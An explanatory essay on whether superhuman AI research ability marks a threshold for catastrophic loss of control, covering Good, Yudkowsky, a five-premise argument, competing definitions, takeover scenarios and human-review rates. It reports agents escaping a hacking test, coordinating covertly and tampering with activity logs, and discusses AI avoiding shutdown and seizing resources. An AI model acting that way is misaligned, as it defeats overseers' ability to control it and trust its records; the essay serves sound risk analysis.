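# Superhuman AI research and engineering as a threshold for catastrophic risk

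## The argument in outline

Some AI researchers believe that the decisive moment in AI development will come when AI systems can do most research and engineering better than people. Such systems could design their own successors and invent new technology, and people might permanently lose control of them. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but it reached a mass audience only in September 2026, after staff at the leading AI companies said publicly that they take it seriously.

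### What research and engineering consist of

Research discovers something new, and engineering makes something work within limits of cost and time. In practice, both follow the same cycle: somebody chooses a problem, proposes an approach, builds it, tests it, interprets the result and decides what to do next. Suppose a team wants a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to run more cheaply. They decide to reduce its memory use, propose storing the model's numbers at lower precision, write the code, and compare the compressed model with the original on a few thousand questions. Accuracy drops by one point. The team then has to work out whether the drop is noise, a bug or a real effect of the lower precision, and whether to spend another week on the idea.

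Building and testing give quick feedback, because code either runs or fails. Research judgement is the skill of choosing problems, interpreting results, deciding which ones to trust, and deciding what to do next, including when to give up on an approach. Mistakes in this judgement may take months to show. Much of the disagreement about how close AI is to the threshold is about how hard research judgement is to automate.

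The example is a piece of AI research, meaning the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. This work uses compute, the computing hardware and time needed to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. Agents now do a growing part of it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, with little human input. An AI system is misaligned if its training leads it to pursue aims that its developers did not intend, even without malice. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them.

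Superhuman skill at research and engineering might yield both better AI and the means to act on the world. Building AI is itself research and engineering, so a system that excels at the work could improve the next system, which could improve the one after it. Research and engineering also gave humans most of their power over the rest of nature. By contrast, superhuman skill at chess only helps a system win more games, and AI has beaten the best human players for decades without anyone losing control of anything as a result.

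### Where the idea comes from

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had served in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, supplied the mechanism that this prediction had largely lacked. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race.

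Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its classic form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. The first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. But it follows only if each round of improvement adds more ability than the next round requires, and ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good also set the bar higher than the argument needs, because a machine could design its successor while being bad at unrelated work, such as writing novels or practicing law.

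Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered what people might want from the same ability. In *AGI Ruin*, posted in June, Yudkowsky (2022) said he would settle for a powerful AI that carries out some "pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. "Pivotal" here means large enough to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example, which he says he does not advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. In the later version hosted by MIRI, he argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do anything on that scale. If he is right, any AI capable of providing this protection would also be dangerous.

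For most of this history, the people making the argument worked outside the industry. That had changed by 28 September 2026, when 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They judge, on evidence they call preliminary, that AI systems improving AI software could compress years of progress into months or less. They are much less certain than Yudkowsky. As Olson (2026) noted in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they list several things that could stop the process, and they treat loss of control as one grave risk among others.

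### The five premises

These writers each put the argument a little differently. Laid out as a chain, it runs as follows.

1. AI will come to do most research and engineering better than people. The comparison is with the best human experts, and the premise sets no date. Chan and colleagues expect far more automation of AI research within a few years, and they think people should take even full automation seriously on that timescale, meaning AI research that goes on at close to its usual pace without human researchers.

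2. Because that work includes building AI, progress will then speed up sharply. Software copies easily, so a company with one expert-level AI researcher has as many as its compute can run. Chan and colleagues put that at millions or more for a single leading company, if such systems cost about as much to run as today's. Those companies employ thousands of human researchers.

3. This ability converts into power to act in the world against opposition. The last two words make the premise demanding. Inventors change the world all the time with other people's money and consent. Here a system has to gain resources and keep them while people are trying to stop it.

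4. Systems this capable will, by default, have aims their developers did not intend. "By default" means with the training methods that developers now have, which shape behaviour and give no direct way to write in an aim. Yudkowsky adds instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An unintended aim could then set a system against people without being hostile to them.

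5. People will not notice and correct this in time. Perhaps the signs never appear, because the system behaves well until it no longer has to. Or they appear, and companies press on for fear of their competitors. Yudkowsky locates nearly all of the danger here, in what he calls the first critical try: the first time anyone runs a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe, when an error cannot be corrected afterwards.

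The argument's conclusion is a permanent loss of human control. Extinction is a further step, since people could in principle survive without being in control. Chan and colleagues describe the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as the extreme end of what loss of control could lead to.

The outcome depends on which premise is false. If premise 3 is false and research ability does not convert into power, a misaligned system does limited harm and its owners can switch it off. If premise 4 is false, the systems follow instructions, and the danger comes from whoever gives them. Chan and colleagues treat that as a separate risk, in which a state or company with such systems escapes the checks that now restrain it.

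Some of the most pessimistic writers do not rely on premise 2. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but beside the point. Their argument needs only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, at whatever speed. Without premise 2, however, the argument depends more on premise 5, because slow progress gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky replies that many of the problems of very capable systems will not show up naturally in weaker ones, so extra years spent with weak systems may teach people less than they hope.

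### Who rejects which premise

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts premise 1 as far as present methods go. NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises an interview in which he argued that heavy reliance on large language models is leading the industry to a "dead end". People who expect bottlenecks reject premise 2, the sharp speed-up. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that models have helped to build their successors for years, and that attempts to have AI train new AI brought minor improvements without big creative leaps. Others reject premise 3 because experiments, supply chains and regulation limit the pace of change however clever the designer is. Optimists about training reject premise 4, the unintended aims. They can cite a view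 that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, attributes to executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. People who regard the failures so far as ordinary engineering faults, including LeCun, dispute premise 5, as do those who expect AI to help make later AI safe.

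Few critics need to reject more than one premise, since the argument fails if any of them is false. Critics who reject different premises may disagree with each other. For example, the view that language models will stall gives no reason to believe that developers could control a system that did not stall.

### Public positions in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X that drew over 150 million views in two days (Forlini, 2026). Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond the best people at nearly all mental work. His forecast of systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) restates premise 3. Fortune (2026) counted this as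 at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023, but this time people still inside the companies agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026). The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026). Yann LeCun said that he was not worried "at all", and that talk of AI killing everyone was frightening the public and hurting the industry (Forlini, 2026).

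LeCun's case rested partly on an incident from July, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky containment. He has a point about the containment, but his claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents had been told to work in isolation from one another but coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. But people found out, and the damage was limited. The incident therefore counts somewhat in favour of premise 4 and, for systems of that strength, somewhat against premise 5.

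The estimates that circulated that month are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton sees a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put 25% on things going "really, really badly", a much looser description. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, Nolan reports, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe from AI advances, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports extremes of 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from LeCun. Hinton says that all such figures are gut feelings.

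Small differences in confidence about the premises are enough to produce the spread in estimates. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises the same probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. If that probability is 50%, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. At 63% it is 10%, and at 90% it is 59%. Dropping premise 2 raises the 63% case from 10% to 16%. These figures cover only loss of control by this route. The risk of extinction would also depend on how likely loss of control is to lead to it, and other routes would add to the total. Even so, an estimate like Hubinger's does not require great confidence in any single premise, though Yampolskiy's does unless he thinks there are many independent routes to the same outcome.

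## What "superhuman at research and engineering" means

People who accept premise 1, that AI will come to do most research and engineering better than people, may have very different systems in mind. One person might imagine a program that writes software faster than any engineer, and another something that could run a chemistry laboratory. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the expected wait.

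### The definitions

The broadest definition is in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that can take over essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". PASTA may be one system or a collection. Karnofsky imagines a collection in which some AIs write papers, others criticise blueprints or judge whether a paper is original, and "manager" AIs assign the work, so no single AI has to be a good scientist.

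PASTA does not have to be superhuman either. Karnofsky argues that innovation today is limited by the slowly growing supply of human minds. Systems merely as good as people at making more such systems would remove that limit, because they could copy themselves. The definition is hard to meet because it requires automating "all" of the human activities involved. A collection of systems that did everything except repair laboratory equipment would still have to wait for people to repair it.

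*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, sets the threshold at what he calls STEM-level AGI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) He means whatever lets human brains do both astrophysics and abstract mathematics, although evolution selected for neither. He gives two examples of feats he expects people to automate only after building such a system, if ever: matching smart humans across all the scientific work in some hard science, and performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating room. He suspects a narrow system could in principle do either, but he very strongly expects people to find a way to build general reasoners first.

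"Smart humans" is vague, and Bensinger later clarified that the comparison is with an individual scientist who is productive and makes varied, original contributions to a field that requires a good understanding of the physical world. He tentatively suggested a bar at the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates, which is below Nobel level. The system also has to run experiments and use physical tools. He thinks the weakest systems above this bar could not carry out a pivotal act, but they worry him because he doubts that AI would stay near the human level for long.

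*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives figures for speed and compute, which Karnofsky and Bensinger do not. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research, and it sets out a series of increasingly capable AI milestones. The first is the superhuman coder, which does the coding involved in AI research while people still choose the experiments. It has to code thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer, and the company has to be able to run thirty such agents per human researcher on 5% of its compute. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore have 30,000 agents, with roughly the coding output of 900,000 copies of its best programmer.

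The next level is the superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same speed and number requirements for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including research judgement. The level above that is the superintelligent AI researcher, which must be far better than the best researcher as well as faster. Measured in doublings, its lead over the best researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, that lead is two doublings. The system's lead must then be four doublings, so its work must be worth 16 times the best researcher's.

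In December 2025 the same group, AI Futures Project, loosened the requirements in its *AI Futures Model*. The model starts with an "automated coder", which only has to do as much coding as the company's human coders would manage without AI. A "superhuman AI researcher" now has to match the research judgement of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the top researcher, using 1% of the company's compute, but it no longer has to be thirty times faster or thirty times more numerous. Two forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive may therefore be about systems with very different capabilities.

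Cotra bases her definition on how much AI research would slow without people, rather than on what the system is like. In January 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, she imagined the leading AI company dismissing its whole technical staff. If its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, AI research is close to fully automated. Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and in her later post she places this threshold among three other milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make any progress at all without people, *parity* when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the AI play worse. The 25% threshold is somewhat beyond parity.

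Heavy dependence on AI is not enough to pass the test. Cotra compares this to farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines but by 100% without people. A company could likewise get most of its research speed from AI and still stop making progress if its human researchers left.

Nobody is going to run this test, so people will have to argue about what the result would be. The test also counts progress from every source. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from training larger models on more hardware by known methods. If AI kept that half going and did the other half only half as well as people, the company's progress would slow by 25%. A company that was buying hardware quickly could therefore come close to passing with fairly mediocre AI researchers.

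### Judgement, numbers, talent and price

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into selecting experiments and carrying them out, and they expect carrying them out to be easier to automate because code is plentiful and easy to check. They guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for results and work out what to try next. Research judgement includes both choosing the next experiment and setting long-term goals, and AI may take over the first long before the second. In Cotra's picture of near-full automation, thousands of agents choose and run the experiments, while people still set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, such as finding algorithms that learn from less data.

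*When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts blog post on *AI 2027*, expresses a wish for more detail in the scenario about the specific activities that make up AI research. The complaint seems fair, because "the job of the best human AI researcher" is a precise standard only if somebody can list what the job involves. The main advantage of Cotra's test is that it doesn't need such a list.

Thirty copies of a researcher and one copy running thirty times as fast do the same amount of labour, but the fast copy finishes sooner on problems where each step depends on the one before, because the thirty copies can't work on those steps at the same time. The fast copy can do a month of such steps in a day, as long as no step involves waiting for an experiment.

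The number of copies depends on how much computing power each one needs. Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of AI researchers by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI's hardware can generate in a day by the number used in a day's work. The hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. That gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. If an expert-level system needed 1,000 times as many tokens for a day's work as those models, the same hardware would support about 20,000 researchers, and 5% of it, the share in the *AI 2027* definition, would support about 1,000.

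It is also unclear how far greater numbers can make up for less talent. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* illustrates this with a puzzle about two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One solver finds the distance the fly covers by adding up an infinite series of trips. Another notices that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. In a large project, choices like this compound. If a weak plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the work takes four times as long. Einstein is the usual example of someone who could not have been replaced by a larger number of less talented people. According to the post, there is a feeling among physicists that somebody else would eventually have found special relativity,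 but that general relativity might not have come until much later without him.

Talent has diminishing returns too. A million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. AI workers might also be several times as productive as people of equal intelligence, because they do not tire and a team can copy whichever member has the rare expertise. This makes it hard to say how many good researchers equal one great one. Chan and colleagues assume in their model that capability gains translate proportionally into more researchers, an assumption they call questionable. They note that if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, capability gains would matter more than their model implies.

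Finally, the definitions differ in what they compare AI with. Bensinger's standard is one scientist, Cotra's is a company's whole technical staff, and Karnofsky's is everyone whose work advances science. An organisation can do things that none of its members can do alone, because it divides up the work and its members catch each other's mistakes. A large collection of narrow systems might therefore qualify as PASTA without any of them being a STEM-level AGI. Bensinger expects general reasoners to arrive before anyone assembles such a collection.

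### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. On this one problem, AI outdid every human expert who had tried it.

Yudkowsky had allowed for this five years earlier, in a September 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how general an AI must be before it can do impressive work. Ngo pointed out that programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding without coming close to general intelligence. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less comfortable with AI designing nanomachinery (molecular-scale machines) that factories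 built by proteins could make. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem", and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact.

He is clearly right about the impact. A proof is text, and having it gives nobody control over anything. Machines that could build more machines would be different, although partial success at making them might be worth very little. In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra the same month, Yudkowsky said that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism brings less than 10% of the impact.

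The two problems may demand different kinds of thinking, though this is harder to settle. Bensinger argues that reasoning about the physical universe involves problems different in kind from those solved by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, which reasoned only about positions on a board. Mathematics resembles Go in that its rules are complete. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can practise on millions of problems and learn for certain which attempts worked. Somebody designing a molecular machine has incomplete knowledge of how the parts behave, and may discover a mistake only after building it.

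But the line between the two is blurry. Protein folding is a problem about the physical world, and a narrow system solved it. If designing nanomachinery breaks down into many such problems, narrow systems might do much of the designing. Yudkowsky's closest colleagues also haven't always set mathematics apart. Bensinger quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in early 2021 that good versions of programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". The proof has not supported this claim so far, though only weeks have passed, and Soares could say that proving one theorem, even this one, is not what he meant by good.

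The more serious difficulty is that AI research has features of both. It takes place on computers and many of its results are quick to check, as in mathematics, but it could also have an enormous impact, as nanomachinery could, if premises 2 and 3 are true. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research by the methods that worked for mathematics, without first learning to design anything physical. This makes Yudkowsky's distinction less reassuring. How far the methods carry over depends on research judgement, because no program can check whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

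The proof does little to settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both expected that AI might do such a thing before it became dangerous. A system that was superhuman at many types of laboratory science and still harmless would be much better evidence for Ngo's position.

### Four more cases

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how close a company is to full automation. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan and colleagues. A company where AI writes most of the code but people choose the problems falls short even of the superhuman coder, because the remaining code may include the hardest parts. It also fails Cotra's test, because progress would stop if the people who choose the problems left.

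Millions of AI researchers who are each average in every field would probably qualify as PASTA, since average researchers do speed up science and there would be a great many of them. Individually, they would fall short of Bensinger's productive scientist and of every rung on the *AI 2027* ladder. They could pass or fail the staff-removal test. A million average attempts may include a brilliant one, which the company would find if a computer could check the answers. If recognising a brilliant idea takes talent, the company might generate it and throw it away.

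A system that matches human experts at everything but costs more than they do is a STEM-level AGI, and it fits the wording of PASTA. But Karnofsky cares about PASTA because copying would end the shortage of minds, and a system this expensive would hardly do that. It doesn't meet the *AI 2027* definitions, and it passes the staff-removal test only if the company can afford enough copies. The system might not stay this expensive. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. If the price fell tenfold a year, near the slow end of that range, a system that cost 100 times as much as an expert would cost the same as one after two years. Even before then, a government might think such a system worth the money for a single important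 problem.

The last case is a system that is superhuman only in software. It beats every human at AI research, including choosing experiments, but cannot do laboratory science, so it is neither PASTA nor a STEM-level AGI. If it is fast and cheap enough, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and its owner could dismiss the technical staff without losing much.

This case separates two premises that a single definition tends to conflate. Premise 2, the sharp speed-up, requires only that AI can do AI research, so Cotra's test and the superhuman AI researcher are the right standards for it. Premise 3 is about power in the world, so PASTA and STEM-level AGI are more relevant to it, because both include physical experiments. Researchers disagree about whether a software-only system would soon produce a successor that can do the rest. Cotra thinks the AI produced by automated research would probably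 be able to learn new skills, including robotics and chip-making, from far less data than present systems need. Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in narrow domains long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

The table applies the definitions to all five cases. The Riemann system is assessed on the proof alone, and the *AI 2027* ladder is the April 2025 version. The table omits the superintelligent AI researcher because none of the cases specifies work that far above the best human's.

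| Case | PASTA | STEM-level AGI | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Staff-removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI writes most code, people choose the problems | No | No | No, unless it can do all the coding at the required speed and cost | No | No |
| Millions of average researchers | Probably | No | No | No | Depends on whether numbers make up for talent |
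| Matches experts but costs more | Yes, as worded | Yes | No | No | Only if the company can afford enough copies |
| Superhuman only in software, including AI research | No | No | Yes, if fast and cheap enough | Yes, if fast and cheap enough | Yes, if the company can run enough copies |

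## Whether the danger arrives suddenly or by degrees

Researchers who call superhuman research ability a threshold have at least four different changes in mind. AI progress might start to sustain itself, AI might become able to maintain and extend an industrial civilisation without people, AI might become able to win a conflict with people, or people might lose the ability to check AI's work. Forecasts also conflate these changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they say how long is left, including the automation of AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a takeover that everyone can see.

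### Four thresholds

Self-sustaining progress is the threshold most like a switch. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases more neutrons that may split more atoms. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. After 1,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 43 at a factor of 0.99 and about 21 billion at a factor of 1.01. The collisions are the same in both cases, and the factor would rise smoothly past one if someone added uranium a little at a time. AI could likewise improve steadily on benchmarks and still have sudden consequences.

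The AI counterpart of a reactor's neutron multiplication factor is the returns to research effort, which determine whether growth in research labour outruns the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 measured their factor as they went and could predict when it would reach one, but nobody can do this for AI yet. A chain reaction also eventually runs out of fuel or blows its fuel apart, so knowing that it has started isn't enough to predict how far it will go.

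Self-sufficiency is much more demanding. In January 2026, Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and supporting infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". To keep running, the systems would have to repair power plants and replace worn-out chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build somewhere to run them. An AI that could do all of this might still be unable to sustain itself if people had never let it run the power plants.

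In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when there will be an AI population that doesn't need humans. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects that going from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots will alone take 10 to 20 years.

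Whether an AI could win a conflict depends partly on its opponent. A system that could defeat today's governments might lose to governments whose own AI was nearly as good. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano sees a one in three chance, on the current trajectory, of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He argues that people might have very little chance against such a system even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre.

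The loss of checking is the most gradual of the four, and there is no particular day on which it becomes a loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures how much AI activity the company's staff look at. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. So people review about one transcript in a million, or fewer. A low rate of human review is weak evidence of a problem on its own, since banks don't have people read every payment either. It matters more whether reviewers could recognise bad work if they saw it, and the paper cites an admission from the industry that teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

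### Which could come first

Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence describes one possible sequence. She wouldn't be shocked if AI could already make some progress in AI research without people, and she expects it to be able to within the next couple of years. A couple of years after that, AI might reach parity, where the work depends more on AI than on people, and within another year people might only be getting in the way. The resulting systems would then take over chip factories, power plants and mines as fast as companies could install them. By the time people were a hindrance there too, every country would depend on an automated military, and Cotra says a takeover would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted one.

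But a takeover could be possible long before it was trivial. An AI without robots can still get people to do physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and Cotra accepts that AI might take over and keep control while still dependent on human labor. Lee describes a scenario where an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this might be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

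Cotra suggested that a few thousand such people might be enough, with robots doing the rest. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because people have to be on site when a robot gets stuck, for example at a mine in Chile. The number affects how bad the outcome would be, because an AI that needs tens of millions of workers can't kill everyone without destroying itself, and its workers could strike or sabotage the machines. If AI can win a conflict before it is self-sufficient, people may lose control without dying out, at least while the AI still needs them.

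Human checking could fail before any of this happens. Pistillo and colleagues stress that the risks they describe don't depend on an intelligence explosion. A company whose progress isn't accelerating can still produce more code than its staff can read. If checking failed first, people would lose their best means of finding out whether the other thresholds were close.

Self-sustaining progress might also come very late, or never. AI might then spread through industry over several decades and become self-sufficient without any explosion. In any case, Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment when somebody agrees to it. He still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, though people could pass it without noticing.

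### How long AI would stay near the human level

How much warning people get depends partly on how long AI stays roughly as good at research as they are. Bensinger, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, expects this stage to be very short or not to happen at all. He argues that human scientists are far below the limit of what a mind could do. They can barely multiply two small multi-digit numbers in their heads and have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Evolution never selected people for science, whereas engineers can optimise an AI for it directly.

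Unlike a brain, software can also be scaled up by adding hardware. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so the hardware used to train the first human-level AI scientist could run a great many copies of it as soon as training ended.

Bensinger then argues that speed, mathematical ability, or skill at using more hardware could each take an AI well past people on its own, and that a long human-level stage requires that none of them does. If there were five such advantages, each with an independent 40% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 92%.

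Working faster and in greater numbers than people is enough to put AI ahead of human researchers only if it already matches them at everything else the job requires. Language models have for years written faster than any person and held more text in view at once, but they lacked other abilities that scientists need, so they were not better scientists than people. If AI gains speed and numbers early, these may make up for the missing abilities, so that it first equals human researchers while still bad at some part of the work. How fast it then pulls ahead depends on how fast that part improves.

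Present systems look more like this than like Bensinger's picture. Chan and colleagues report that AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that such models have not taken over whole white-collar jobs because they lack some abilities to learn, though he too expects superintelligence by 2030. Systems with such uneven abilities do not reach the human level at a single moment.

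Bensinger's example is Go, where AI went in a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. Progress was slower in chess, where programs could play at a passable amateur level in the 1960s but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Research requires many skills, and AI may improve at some as quickly as it did at Go and at others as slowly as it did at chess.

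### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky and Soares use a second analogy to suggest that a small improvement in a general mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts and no special engineering module. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that AI could cross a similar threshold, but admit that nobody knows where it is. Crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research.

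The comparison with brain size is less alarming than it sounds. By the figures given with it, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That equals between five and six successive increases as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models became much more useful, but no single step produced a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

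Ngo explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Their brains are so alike, and the two lines separated so recently, that he doubted people had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributed most of the difference to a range of small adaptations and to culture. Chimpanzees have general intelligence but little means of passing on what they learn, so there was hardly any selection for using it on technology. Once people could copy each other accurately, knowledge accumulated, and abilities that helped with learning and teaching became much more valuable. AI systems learn from human writing from the start, so later ones can't make this gain again.

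Yudkowsky didn't accept this, but he declined to list the abilities he thought GPT-like systems lacked because, he said, a correct list would help people build AGI. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders can't assess his view. The record of language models since then fits Ngo's account better. Yudkowsky and Soares now accept part of his account. They concede that language and science may not be thresholds for systems that had some of both from the beginning.

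Besides culture, small gains in reliability could also produce a jump. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such projects. Raising that rate to 99.9% would be hardly noticeable on single steps, but the system would then finish about 90% of the projects.

### A few years of human-level AI

Some safety researchers object to arguments that skip over the human-level stage, even when they share much of the worry. If AI about as good as human experts existed for two or three years before anything far better, people would already recognise how important AI is by the time superhuman AI arrived. During those years, developers could study misbehaviour in systems that were dangerous but still containable, and use the same systems for security and alignment work. People would also have capable AI of their own,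 so a later AI would have to be stronger to win a conflict with them.

But those expert-level systems would also be doing AI research, and the better they were at it, the sooner the stage would end. It would last only if that research proved slow or companies held back.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think AI that beats top experts at virtually every task could follow very soon after a superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put 35–65% on AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which could leave only months between the two. They have again changed their definition of a superhuman AI researcher, to roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without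 AI. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, at the pace they then measured, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On that timeline, there would be many years when AI did much of the work and people still did some of it.

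### Byrnes's different kind of AI

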